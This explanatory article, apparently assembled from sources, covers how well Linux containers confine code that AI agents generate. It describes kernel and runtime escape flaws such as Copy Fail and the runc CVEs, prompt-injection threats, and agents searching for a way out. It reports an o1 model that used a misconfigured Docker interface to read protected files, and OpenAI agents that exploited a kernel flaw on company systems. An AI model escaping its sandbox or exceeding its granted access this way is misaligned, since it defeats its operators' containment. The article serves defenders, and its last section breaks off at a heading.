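# Containers as a security boundary for running model-generated code

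## What does a container isolate, and what does it share?

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the computer they run on, called the host. Each container has its own file system, process list and network address, but it shares the host and its kernel with every other container there. The kernel is the privileged core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and processes. A virtual machine, by contrast, boots its own kernel.

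AI systems that write code also run it, usually in a sandbox, an environment meant to confine it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest inference providers typically use stronger barriers than standard containers, such as small virtual machines. Much of the open-source agent software, and the tooling developers run on their own computers, uses standard containers for performance and compatibility.

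Containers first met two practical needs. Developers wanted to ship a program with everything it needs, including particular versions of libraries and tools. Operators wanted to run many workloads on one machine without letting one use up the resources the others needed. Docker, the company whose software made containers popular, traces the kernel features behind them to the mid-2000s. Namespaces, which give a container its own view of the system, reimplemented features of OpenVZ, a 2005 system for dividing up a Linux server, and were in the mainstream kernel by July 2008. Work on control groups, which limit resource use, began in 2006. Docker says control groups help keep uptime and performance steady on shared platforms when some applications misbehave.

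The misbehaving application in that account is a noisy neighbor, a much weaker threat than a program that tries to escape its container. Hosting companies rented OpenVZ containers to strangers, so protection between customers always mattered somewhat. But compatibility still shapes the defaults. Docker describes both its standard filter on requests to the kernel and its standard access-control profile as "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility".

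### From the model's output to the processor

A language model produces text, and an agent program around it acts on that text. In the experiments by Marchand and colleagues, the model works in a loop and can call a tool that runs shell commands. When it does, the agent program passes the command to Docker, which executes it in a new shell inside a running container.

Suppose the command runs a short Python script that writes results to a file. The shell finds the Python interpreter in the container's image, the packaged file system from which the container started. The host stacks the image's layers of files into a single directory tree and adds a writable layer on top. The image does not itself enforce isolation.

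A container runtime such as runc is a privileged program that has the kernel create the container's restricted view of the system, sets its limits, gives up rights the container should not have and starts its first process. The Docker daemon is a background service that sits above the runtime and accepts requests to create and manage containers. It runs as root, with the administrator's full power, unless the operator chooses "rootless" mode. When a command arrives for a container that is already running, the runtime starts the new process under the container's restrictions and then has no further role in running it.

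From then on, the script's instructions run on the host's processor without emulation. The processor runs them in an unprivileged mode, where a program can do little besides calculate and use its own memory. To open a file, send network traffic or start another process, the script has to make a system call, which switches the processor into privileged mode and runs the kernel's code. The host's own programs and every neighboring container use the same kernel.

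### What each mechanism restricts

Namespaces restrict which system resources a process can refer to. The Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, which cover mounted file systems, process IDs, network devices and ports, user and group IDs, host names, message queues, the control-group hierarchy and two clocks. The two clocks measure elapsed time, so all containers still share the date. They also share the keyring, the kernel's store for cryptographic keys. Docker therefore blocks the system calls that would change the date or use the keyring. But Docker leaves user namespaces off by default, so root inside a container has the same user ID as root on the host.

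Linux capabilities keep that root user weak. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided the administrator's power into separate rights, which the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* describes one by one. `CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE` lets a process use low-numbered network ports, `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` lets it ignore file permissions, and `CAP_SYS_MODULE` lets it load new code into the kernel. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` covers so many operations that the manual says one could plausibly call it "the new root". Docker grants a short list and withholds the rest. (Object capabilities, an idea from operating-system research, are something else despite the name.)

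Control groups can limit how much processor time, memory and disk traffic a group of processes uses, and how many processes it contains. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes a tree in which every process belongs to exactly one group and no group can override a limit set higher up. If a group reaches its hard memory limit and the kernel cannot reclaim enough memory, the kernel kills a process in the group. There is no hard limit by default, so this protection exists only where someone has set one. Heo also calls the memory accounting "not completely water-tight", though it tracks all major uses. Control groups do not stop one container from reading another's data.

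Seccomp filters restrict which system calls a process can make. The kernel runs a small filter program on each call and allows it, refuses it or kills the caller. Docker's default filter disables about 44 of more than 300 calls, so the shared kernel still handles over 250. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox". Filtering is meant to reduce how much kernel code, and therefore how many kernel bugs, a program can reach.

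Mandatory access control adds rules that a program cannot relax, even for files it owns. On Linux the two common systems are AppArmor, whose rules refer to file paths, and SELinux, which attaches labels to processes and files. Docker generates an AppArmor profile and loads it into the kernel. An older published version of this profile generally permits file access but forbids mounting file systems and writing to sensitive parts of `/proc` and `/sys`, the directories through which the kernel exposes its settings. The profile applies to containers, not to the Docker daemon, which runs with root privileges.

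### One file-open call

The script now opens an existing file, `/work/results.csv`, for writing. The request passes through these checks:

1. **Seccomp.** The kernel runs the filter before it acts on the call. The filter receives the number that stands for "open" and the raw arguments. One argument is the memory address of the file's name, and filters may not follow addresses. A filter can therefore forbid opening files at all, or opening them in certain modes, but it cannot tell a results file from a password file. Docker's default filter allows the call.
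2. **Mount namespace.** The kernel copies the name into its own memory and follows the path, starting from the container's root directory. Host files outside the container's mounts have no name here. If an operator has mounted a host directory at `/work`, though, the path leads straight into the host's file system.
3. **File permissions and Linux capabilities.** The permission code in the Linux kernel's *linux/fs/namei.c* refuses writes to a read-only file system or an immutable file. It then compares the process's user and group with the file's permissions. If they forbid access, `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` can reverse the refusal. A user namespace matters at this step, because it determines which host user the process counts as and whether its capabilities extend to this file.
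4. **Control group.** The same function consults the group's rules on devices, which matter when the name refers to something like a raw disk.
5. **Mandatory access control.** The function ends with a call to whatever security module the host uses. SELinux decides here, while AppArmor decides slightly later in the same open, at a point where the full path is available.

If every check succeeds, the kernel returns a number that the script can use to write to the file. The kernel counts the memory used to cache the file's contents toward the memory usage of the container's control group.

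All of these checks are part of the kernel and depend on records in its memory, such as the process's user ID, capabilities, namespaces and seccomp filter. The layers back each other up against configuration mistakes. For example, if an operator grants one capability too many, AppArmor may still refuse the dangerous operation. They give much less protection against a flaw in the kernel, because a process that uses a bug in a network driver to overwrite kernel memory can change the records on which every check relies. Seccomp helps by preventing the process from reaching some of the buggy code.

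### What the isolation depends on

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) explains why users have to trust the shared core of a system. It considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program, would be sufficient. Lampson rejected it as impractical because it would rule out even requests to the supervisor, roughly what is now the kernel. He instead proposed that any program the confined one calls must be either confined as well or trusted. No one can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it.

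Security engineers now use the term trusted computing base for all the code and hardware that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. For a container it includes:

- the processor, its firmware and any device that can write directly to memory;
- the entire host kernel, with its drivers and loaded modules, because all of it runs with the same privilege;
- the container runtime, the daemon and the code that unpacks images;
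- on a cluster, the orchestrator that decides what runs where, such as the control plane of Kubernetes.

Isolation also depends on correct configuration, even if the kernel has no bugs. Docker warns that only trusted users should control its daemon, because anyone who controls it can start a container that mounts the host's entire file system with write access.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a proposed security design for agents on Kubernetes, sets nearly the same trust boundary. It trusts the control plane, the kernel and the runtime, but not the model, the agent process, anything the agent retrieves or any code it generates. The programs in the image are also outside the trusted computing base for the host's safety, since a sound container should protect the host even if all of them are malicious. The safety of data inside the container does depend on these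 programs, because any of them may be able to read it.

### What the code might do

A model that is allowed to run code in a container can skip the usual first step of a break-in, which is finding a way to run code. Marchand and colleagues write that code execution in the container is "granted by design". Their experiments give a model a shell, usually as root inside the container, and test whether it can read a file on the host.

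That test addresses the most serious danger, an escape to the host. The code might also read the data of other tenants, the mutually distrusting users of the same machine, through the host or something else they share. It might send data out, or use so much memory, disk or processor time that other work stops. Protection against one of these dangers implies little about protection against the others. For example, a script can find a password in its own container and post it to a website without escaping. The network namespace gives a container separate network interfaces, but Docker normally connects them to a virtual switch through which the container can reach neighboring containers and the internet, so blocking outbound traffic requires a separate policy.

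Lampson was concerned with this third danger. He thought programmers already knew well enough how to prevent unauthorized access, and he asked what could still leak once they had done so. He found three kinds of route. The first is storage that the confined program can write and another program can read, including things people don't usually think of as storage. For example, if a system never lets a file be open for reading and writing at once, a confined program with only read access can open and close the file to pass bits to a program with write access. The second is legitimate output, such as the bill for the program's services, which can carry a hidden message. The third, which he called covert channels, consists of effects never meant to carry information, such as the load a program places on the machine. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately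 complex system. Where closing a channel would take too many resources, he suggested limiting how much information it can carry.

How likely each danger is depends on why the code is harmful. The simplest of the three main cases is faulty code, such as a loop that fills the disk or a command that deletes the wrong directory. Such code isn't written to find kernel flaws, so resource limits and carefully chosen mounts prevent most of the damage.

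The second case is prompt injection, where someone else directs what the code does. An agent reads a web page, log line or support ticket that contains hidden instructions and writes the program they call for. The attacker often wants credentials or private data, so controlling outbound traffic matters as much as preventing escape. The instructions can also include an exploit that a skilled person prepared in advance.

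The third case is an agent that looks for a way out on its own. It can inspect its surroundings, try something, read the error message and try again, while a fixed malicious script can do this only in ways its author foresaw. The agent may do this to complete its task, without any wish to be free. Marchand and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI documented in 2024, in which its o1 model, while pursuing its assigned task in a security exercise, found a misconfigured Docker interface on the evaluation host and used it to start containers and read protected files.

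Podala Narasimha's list of adversaries includes injected content, malicious generated code and plain model error, but omits a model with aims of its own. The design covers that case anyway, because it assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent's choices. This is a demanding assumption for an agent that merely makes mistakes, but it lets the operator decide what the container must withstand without first working out what caused a harmful command.

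## How have flaws in the shared kernel let code out of containers?

Every check in the file-open example relies on records in the kernel's memory. Linux has no single object that represents a container. A process is "in a container" when the entries in its record have restrictive values, and the kernel has no independent copy to check them against.

A program cannot normally change these entries, because the processor stops unprivileged code from writing to kernel memory. But some flaws let a program send an unusual request that makes the kernel itself write data in the wrong place. If the program can direct that write to its own process record, it can give itself the host administrator's user ID and capabilities and replace its namespaces with the host's. All the restrictions then fail together, as would any additional mechanism that kept its settings in kernel memory.

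An attacker can also exploit a write flaw without changing those records. The kernel keeps recently used file contents in memory, in the page cache, to avoid reading them from disk again. If a process can alter the cached copy of a program that the host later runs as root, the host will run the attacker's code with root's privileges, even though the attacker's own process record is still as restrictive as before.

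Security advisories usually class both kinds of flaw as local privilege escalation, which means that someone who can already run code on the machine, as an agent with a shell can, gains more rights, typically root's. Becoming root is not always an escape, because a process may become root inside its container and still be restricted by the container's namespaces, filters and reduced capabilities.

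### From Dirty COW to Dirty Pipe

Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195), disclosed in October 2016, was a flaw in the kernel's memory management. When a program writes to a private mapping of a read-only file, the kernel should make a private copy of the page and write to that, a technique called copy-on-write. The kernel did this in several steps, and stopped requiring write permission once it had made the copy. If another thread of the program discarded the copy before the write, the kernel wrote to the original page in the page cache. Any user could therefore change files they were only allowed to read, and so become root. The fix makes the kernel keep requiring write permission and record separately that it has made a copy.

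The flaw had been exploitable for about nine years. Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, wrote in the fix that he had tried to repair it eleven years earlier, but that a later change to address problems on one type of processor had undone the repair.

CVE-2022-0185 was an arithmetic mistake in the code that reads options for mounting a file system. The kernel collects the options in a buffer of 4,096 bytes. Before adding another option, it compared the option's length with the space left, which it calculated as 4,096 − 2 − the number of bytes already used. With 4,095 bytes used, the result should have been −1. But the kernel used numbers that cannot be negative, so the result wrapped around to about 18 billion billion and any option seemed to fit. The kernel then wrote past the end of the buffer into neighboring kernel memory. The faulty check dated from 2019, and the fix, in January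 2022, replaced the subtraction with an addition, which cannot drop below zero.

A container's settings determined whether it could reach this code. The code required `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, but a process could meet that requirement by creating its own user namespace, where it holds every capability. Docker's default filter stopped containers from creating user namespaces, but Kubernetes applied no filter by default, so its containers could reach the flaw. The team that discovered the flaw used it to break out of containers in a Google bounty program.

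Max Kellermann found Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) while investigating damaged log files at a web-hosting company. A pipe passes data from one program to another. To avoid copying, the kernel can put part of a file into a pipe by storing a reference to the file's page in the page cache. Each slot in the pipe has a flag that controls whether the kernel can append later data to the same page. The kernel did not clear this flag when it reused a slot, so later writes to the pipe could change the cached file. The fix sets the flag to zero. The omission dated from 2016 but was harmless until 2020, when a separate change introduced this use of the flag.

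### Copy Fail

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), which became public in April 2026, let a process change four bytes at a time in the cached copy of any file it could read. A process in a default Docker container had everything it needed to exploit the flaw.

The flaw crossed between containers because they share the kernel's page cache. The kernel holds file contents there in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and the next program to read a file gets the same pages. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) explains that no namespace creates a separate page cache. The kernel attaches cached pages to the underlying file on the host, whatever path a process took to reach it.

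Containers often share files. The runtime can store an image layer once and identify it by a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. In Im's example, an application image built on a standard Python image shares the Python layer with it, and both share a Debian layer with a Redis database image. If all three run on one host, they can use the same Debian files and the same cached pages even though the images have different names, which saves disk space and memory.

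This sharing is normally safe because the common layers are read-only. When a container opens one of their files for writing, the file system first copies the file into that container's own writable layer, and the other containers still read the original. Copy Fail bypassed the code that makes this copy and changed the cached page that the containers shared.

The root cause lay in the kernel's cryptography code, which ordinary programs can use through a type of socket called AF_ALG. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) traces the flaw to an interaction between several reasonable design choices:

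- The kernel can pass a file's cached pages to the cryptography code by reference, which avoids copying them.
- A 2017 change made some encryption operations faster by using the same memory for input and output.
- One algorithm, used by the network-encryption standard IPsec, treats its output area as scratch space and writes four bytes beyond the intended end.

Together, these choices made the kernel write to pages it should only have read. The fix reverses the 2017 change, so the kernel no longer puts cached file pages in the output area.

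Each write changed only four bytes, but a process could repeat it elsewhere in the file until it had replaced as much as the attacker wanted. The effect depended on the file. Changing a program that runs with root's rights inside the container made the attacker root there. The first public demonstration used such a program, and Im says some readers thought the attack could do nothing more.

Changing a file in a shared layer affected other containers that used that layer. Im demonstrates this with a compromised container and an unrelated, hardened payments service that ran on the same machine and used the same Python layer. When the service loaded the altered Python file, it ran the attacker's code, which would have had the same access to data as the service. An attacker could also escape the container entirely by changing a program that the host runs as root, which Im demonstrates on a Kubernetes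 machine in Amazon's cloud.

Kubernetes permissions that keep tenants apart did not prevent the attack. An attacker who had no rights over another tenant's containers, but was allowed to start a container on the same machine, could choose an image that shared layers with the victim's. A service that starts every customer's sandbox from one standard image would be especially exposed, because its tenants would have nearly all their files in common.

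Most detection tools would have missed the change. The kernel did not mark the altered page as modified, so the file on disk did not change. Scanners that check images or compare files on disk with known fingerprints read the original contents. The alteration disappeared when the kernel dropped the page from memory or the machine restarted. Im says a tool that checks the memory of running programs could in principle detect the change.

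Copy Fail was also unusually reliable. Im writes that kernel attacks from one container to another usually corrupt kernel memory and are fragile, because they often need exact timing or work only on certain kernel versions. Copy Fail needed neither exact timing nor a version-specific payload. Xint Code, the security group that helped find the flaw, writes in *Copy Fail* that the same short script works on every Linux distribution shipped since 2017. The group tested four: Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) and SUSE. The broader claim is plausible because the others use the same kernel code and mostly ship with the cryptography interface switched on.

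The flaw went unreported for more than eight years. The University of Toronto credits its discovery to Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, with help from AI-assisted analysis by the Xint Code team. According to Xint Code, an automated scan of the kernel's cryptography code found the flaw after about an hour. The same scan found other serious flaws.

Researchers disclosed two more kernel flaws in 2026, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia. vuln.today's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* places Dirty Frag in the same family as Dirty Pipe and Copy Fail. In all three, one part of the kernel shares a cached page that is supposed to stay unchanged, and another part writes to it. Fixing one such flaw does not fix other kernel code that relies on shared pages staying unchanged.

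Operators who could not update the kernel immediately could block the socket type Copy Fail needed. For workloads that need strong isolation, Im recommends against relying on containers at all and suggests virtual machines or gVisor, which answers most system calls outside the host kernel. Virtual machines reduce the problem but do not remove it, because a guest can still trigger flaws in the host's networking code, as Yibelo describes in *PwnEscape*.

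### How many such flaws are there?

Lin, Lei and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the problem in *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (2018). They ran a selection of known exploits inside containers with default settings, and many still worked. Linux capabilities, seccomp and mandatory access control protected against privilege escalation better than namespaces and control groups did. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its results depend on the kernels of that time and the exploits that had been published.

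Google's kernelCTF contest rewards people for working exploits against Linux in a hardened environment that exposes less of the kernel than usual. By early November, contestants had demonstrated 26 privilege escalation exploits in 2026, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). The count shows that people keep finding usable flaws in a hardened system, but it doesn't measure how many flaws the kernel has, because it depends on how many people compete and what they choose to submit.

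OpenAI searched more systematically, using an automated system that finds kernel flaws, writes exploits for them and drafts patches. It described the system in *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, 2026. In one run, the system confirmed 948 local privilege escalation flaws in Linux at a cost of $1.2 million. The run took about 30 hours, as Amprazis (2026) reports in *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες*.

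Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes AI scout agents that picked out promising parts of the kernel and analyst agents that looked for suspicious logic in them. OpenNET puts the selected code at 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the total. Triage agents then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine and confirmed 1,724. Exploit agents turned 948 of these into working exploits that gain root access. Others yielded exploits that only leak information. OpenNET counts 291 of these, while Fikar, in *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře*, counts 219, so one of them may have swapped two digits.

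OpenNET reports that the exploits for the 948 flaws worked on typical Linux distributions with standard defenses switched on. These defenses place the kernel at a random position in memory, stop it from running code in a program's memory or accidentally reading that memory, and check data that it copies to and from programs. People then reviewed every exploit and patch. The agents also devised at least ten new techniques for exploiting the kernel or getting past its defenses. One agent's attempts kept crashing QEMU, the program that ran its test machine. The agent traced the crashes to a flaw in QEMU, and the system then produced an exploit for it.

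The cost was about $1,280 per root exploit. OpenNET compares this with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests pay for a similar exploit. A prize also has to reward skill and the risk of finding nothing, so it doesn't directly measure what a human-made exploit costs to produce. Even so, an attacker with comparable tools would need a far smaller budget than before, and finding a single usable flaw costs much less than repeating the whole run.

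The count of 948 depends heavily on which model does the searching, and it is not the total number of such flaws in Linux. Fikar reports that the model found about five times as many privilege escalation flaws as an earlier OpenAI model had in July, even though developers kept patching the kernel in between. The 93% of the kernel that the agents did not select probably contains additional flaws, but fewer per line, because the scouts chose the parts where flaws seemed most likely.

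### How many can code in a container reach?

The 948 exploits give root to a local user of an ordinary Linux system. Code in a default container can access less of the system. An exploit may need a system call that seccomp blocks, a device file that the container lacks, or, like CVE-2022-0185, a new user namespace. Another may give root only inside the container. However, Docker's default filter allows most system calls, and before Docker changed its profiles, a default container allowed everything that Copy Fail needed.

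The nearest available figure comes from kernelCTF's hardened environment. OpenNET reports that 21 of OpenAI's root exploits, about 2% of the 948, worked there, along with 25 that leak information. The 21 are nearly as many privilege escalation exploits as contestants had demonstrated there all year.

The number of container escapes may differ from 21, because kernelCTF and a default Docker container restrict different things, so an exploit that fails in one may succeed in the other. Counting the escapes would require running all 948 exploits from inside a default container and checking whether each one gains access to the host or to a neighboring container. The count would also vary between Docker and Kubernetes, and with the kernel features that a distribution turns on.

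For an operator, whether any exploit works matters more than the share of flaws an attacker can use. If 2% were the right figure for containers, an attacker would still have 21 flaws to try. Restrictions on system calls do more good when they cut off whole parts of the kernel, because they also block flaws that nobody has found yet.

### How quickly do fixes reach the host?

OpenAI says that kernel maintainers are moving quickly to patch the flaws. Amprazis reports that 61 of the 948 already had fixes at publication. Fikar dates the audit to October, so the maintainers had at most about five weeks. Fixing 61 flaws in that time is fast for people who must check each change, but it is only about 6% of the total. At that rate, the remaining 887 would take about 73 weeks. This estimate is crude, since the maintainers may have received the reports late in the period and could speed up. OpenAI's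 system drafted a patch for every flaw, so the slower work is now reviewing the patches and making sure they break nothing.

A fix in the main kernel does not protect a host until the distribution ships it and the operator installs it, usually with a restart. Copy Fail shows how long this can take. Researchers reported the flaw on March 23, 2026, and developers added the fix to the main kernel on April 1. The flaw became public on April 29, and a working exploit was available within a day. By April 30, the University of Toronto was passing on reports of attacks.

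Docker (2026) writes that the exploit became public before many distributions had patched kernels available. In a post dated May 27, four weeks after disclosure, Docker still listed no kernel fix for Ubuntu, although Debian and RHEL 9 had one. In the meantime, Docker changed its default settings, which protected many containers on unpatched hosts. The fix had been in the public kernel code for four weeks before disclosure, and a careful reader could have worked out what it repaired.

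Such delays continued in October 2026, when The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* reported that Ubuntu and RHEL lacked fixes for a flaw in the kernel's networking code, which kept using memory after releasing it. Anthropic said it had used the flaw to run commands as root on servers with Multipath TCP, an extension that lets one connection use several network routes.

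Even short patching delays can add up. Suppose three kernel flaws become public within six weeks, code in a container can exploit all three, and an operator patches each one seven days after disclosure. If the exposure periods do not overlap, the host is exposed for 3 × 7 = 21 of 42 days, or half the time, even though the operator met a one-week patching target for every flaw.

If disclosures come at random times, some exposed periods overlap, so the exposed share is a little lower. With an average of r disclosures per day and a patching delay of d days, the expected share of time exposed is 1 − e^(−rd), where e is about 2.718. Three disclosures in 42 days give r = 1/14. The table compares evenly spaced disclosures, one every 14 days, with random ones at the same average rate.

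| Days from disclosure to patch | Time exposed, evenly spaced | Time exposed, random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 7 | 50% | 39% |
| 14 | 100% | 63% |
| 28 | 100% | 86% |

With a four-week delay, like the one Ubuntu users faced with Copy Fail, the host would be exposed most or all of the time. Patching within a day would cut that to 7% of the time, but only if a fix exists on the day of disclosure. An operator who has to wait for the distribution can shorten the exposure only by blocking the affected part of the kernel or moving the workload elsewhere.

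The rate of three flaws in six weeks is an assumption and covers only flaws reachable from the container. OpenAI's findings suggest that the rate could be higher for a while. If 21 of the 948 were reachable and became public one week apart, a host that patched each one seven days later would be exposed for 21 straight weeks. Releasing several fixes together would shorten that period, because the host could apply them all with one update and one restart.

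The calculation also counts time only from disclosure. Anyone who had found Copy Fail earlier could have used it at any time since 2017, and patching promptly would not have helped. This matters more for agents that can find or adapt exploits themselves. OpenAI's agents have used a kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362, to gain privileges on the company's systems, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems*.

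## How do runtimes and configuration let code out?

Code can also escape a container without a kernel bug, because the container runtime normally runs as root on the host and the kernel lets root do almost anything. To prepare a container, the runtime creates device files and links inside the image's directory tree and mounts other files over them, doing some of this before the container's restrictions take effect. An attacker who made the image, or who can write to the container, can choose some of the files the runtime works on.

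Many of the runtime flaws that let code out involve symbolic links, which are small files that redirect one path to another. Suppose an image contains a link called `/data` that points to `/etc`. A program inside the finished container follows it to the container's own `/etc`, but a runtime that has not yet switched to the container's root directory follows it to the host's `/etc`. Another process can also swap in a link after the runtime checks that a path leads to an ordinary file but before it uses the path. A runtime can avoid both errors by looking up the path once, without leaving the container's directory tree, and then using a handle to the file it found instead of the path.

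### The runc flaws

CVE-2019-5736, made public in February 2019, let a malicious container run code as root on the host. The kernel gives every process a path to the program file it is running. While runc was starting a process in a container, that path led to the host's own runc program, and the container could use it to overwrite the program with the attacker's code, which the host then ran.

*CVE-2019-5736*, by the runc maintainer Aleksa Sarai (2019), describes two situations in which this could happen. Someone had to run a command, even a harmless one, as root in either a new container made from the attacker's image or an existing container that the attacker had been able to write to. The second situation is normal for an agent whose commands Docker runs in an existing container, as in the experiments by Marchand and colleagues. An attacker in 2019 might have had to wait for an administrator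 to enter the container, but every tool call by such an agent makes Docker run a command there.

Docker's default AppArmor profile did not block the attack, but user namespaces did as long as root in the container was not root on the host. The fix, which Sarai explains in *nsenter* (2019), makes runc run from a temporary copy of itself so that the container can no longer reach the original.

In CVE-2024-21626, from January 2024, runc left a handle to a host directory open while it set a new process's working directory. An attacker could therefore make the process start with a working directory outside the container. The kernel looks up relative file names from the working directory, so the process could name host files that its mount namespace should have hidden. OSV's *CVE-2024-21626* (2024) adds that variants of the attack could overwrite programs on the host.

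The attacker again had to use a malicious image or run a new command in an existing container. Sarai (2024) writes in *runc* that user namespaces and SELinux reduce the damage from an escape but do not fully prevent one. The fix closes unneeded handles before the container's program starts and checks that the working directory is inside the container.

In November 2025, the maintainers disclosed three related flaws, which Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, describes together:

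- **CVE-2025-31133.** runc hides sensitive files in `/proc` by mounting the empty device `/dev/null` over them, but it did not make sure that `/dev/null` was the real device. If an attacker had replaced it with a link to a kernel settings file, runc mounted that file into the container with write access. Some of these settings determine which programs the kernel starts with full host privileges.
- **CVE-2025-52565.** runc made the same mistake when it set up the container's console device.
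- **CVE-2025-52881.** runc applies an AppArmor or SELinux label to a new process by writing to a file in `/proc`. An attacker could redirect this write to another file there, so that the process started without its label. Redirecting runc's writes to a more dangerous file could crash the host or allow an escape.

Docker's default AppArmor profile would have blocked an attack that used only the first flaw, and the default SELinux policy should have blocked one that used only the second. An attacker could get past those defenses by combining either flaw with the third, CVE-2025-52881. Neither AppArmor nor SELinux could stop the full version of the third flaw, because runc has enough privilege to write to any file in `/proc`.

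CVE-2025-52881 was possible because an earlier fix was too narrow. In 2019, the maintainers fixed a previous version of the flaw by checking that the label was written to a real `/proc` file, but they did not check that it was the right file. Sarai says the maintainers knew this check was too weak and were working on a better one when the new reports arrived.

This time, the maintainers audited every write that runc makes and released more than 20 patches, which extensively changed how runc looks up paths. The new lookups can fail when another process renames or mounts something at the same moment. As a result, some containers on busy machines failed to start, with an error warning of a possible attack. Sarai measured a failure rate of about 3% in a deliberately harsh test, and the maintainers responded by making runc retry more often.

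Changing runtimes would not have avoided the problem, since two alternatives, crun and youki, appeared to have similar flaws. The developers of LXC, an older container system, do not treat such bugs as security issues, because they consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure.

In 2026, researchers found another link-following flaw in runc, CVE-2026-41579. A malicious image could make runc create a few links with fixed names in a host directory, or delete a file called `ptmx`. Docker was not affected because, unlike Podman and containerd, it adds a layer that hides the malicious link.

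Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N6TD9MF6 · opencontainers/runc* records that an unreleased model found the flaw in April and rated its severity high. Sarai (2026), in *CVE-2026-41579*, rates it low, at 3.3 out of 10. According to the model's report, an attacker could delete the host's real `/dev/ptmx`, which programs need to open terminals. Sarai replies that in that case runc stops with an error before it reaches the faulty code. Sarai's rating is more convincing because the test in Anthropic's record used a harmless directory and did not cover the damaging case.

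### When does an agent control mounts or build files?

Exploiting the three flaws of November 2025 requires a container with custom mounts. If the operator configures the container and the agent only sends commands to it, the agent does not choose the mounts, even if it is root inside the container.

But Sarai warns that a Dockerfile, the recipe from which Docker builds an image, can also request mounts for individual build steps. Coding agents often write Dockerfiles, so an agent that can call a build service can choose the mounts on the build machine. It may have this control even if its own sandbox has no access to Docker. For example, it may edit a Dockerfile in a repository that an automated service builds later. The attack would then reach the build machine, which often holds credentials for publishing software. A person who reviews the change before the build may not recognize an unusual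 mount as dangerous.

An agent can also gain this control through Kubernetes. If it has permission to create pods, which are groups of containers that Kubernetes starts together, it can set their mounts itself.

CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, considers the flaws most serious where people can introduce unchecked images, and much less serious where operators use a controlled set of images. An agent that writes its own Dockerfiles puts its operator in the riskier group, even if the operator has no outside tenants. Building images from those Dockerfiles in a disposable virtual machine without credentials would limit the damage.

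### What GPU support adds

A standard container cannot use the host's graphics processors (GPUs). The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives it access by adding a hook, a program that runc calls while setting up the container. The hook runs on the host with high privileges and mounts drivers and libraries into the container before all the restrictions are in place. It is therefore part of the trusted computing base and has the same difficult job as runc.

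In 2024, the security company Wiz found CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The toolkit looked up library files in the image and later mounted them by name without checking them again. An attacker who controlled the image could change where a name pointed between those two steps and make the toolkit mount the host's entire file system into the container. The mount was read-only, but it included the socket that controls Docker, which Wiz used to take over the host. Several cloud providers were vulnerable, and in some cases Wiz could have taken over a Kubernetes cluster shared by many customers.

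NVIDIA's first patch was incomplete, and the remaining vulnerability was assigned CVE-2025-23359. The original flaw also affected gVisor, because the toolkit could still place host files inside gVisor's sandbox.

CVE-2025-23266 had a simpler cause. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) traces it to a failure to restrict environment variables before starting a hook. Environment variables are settings passed to a program when it starts, and some affect which code it loads. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that one hook inherited these settings from the image, so a malicious image could make the hook run the attacker's code as root on the host. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw, and operators who could not update could disable the hook.

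The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, which is critical, but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* rates it one step lower, mainly because of the access an attacker needs beforehand. The difference matters little to a service that runs customers' images on shared GPUs, since every customer already has that access. SC Media reports that Wiz analyzed more than 100,000 cloud environments and predicted that about 37% of cloud environments could be vulnerable. The share in which an outsider could supply an image must be smaller.

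Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes another flaw in which something can change after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. Version 1.19.1 fixes the flaw. Most agent-written scripts do not need a GPU, so an operator can avoid this risk by running them on hosts without the toolkit.

The table shows what an attacker needs for each of the main flaws.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | First fixed version |
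|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-5736 | A malicious image, or a new root command in a container the attacker can write to | Docker 18.09.2 |
| CVE-2024-21626 | A malicious image, or a new command in an existing container | runc 1.1.12 |
| The three flaws of November 2025 | Control over mounts or a Dockerfile | runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 or 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| CVE-2026-41579 | A malicious image, run without Docker | runc 1.3.6, 1.4.3 or 1.5.0-rc.3 |
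| CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23359 | A malicious image on a host with the toolkit | Toolkit 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | A malicious image on a host with the toolkit | Toolkit 1.17.8 |

An agent that can only run commands in a fixed container could have exploited the first two flaws, but runc has included fixes for both since early 2024. The other flaws require more control. Runtime fixes are also easier to install than kernel fixes. The host starts runc afresh for each new container or command, so an update takes effect without a reboot.

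### Access that needs no software flaw

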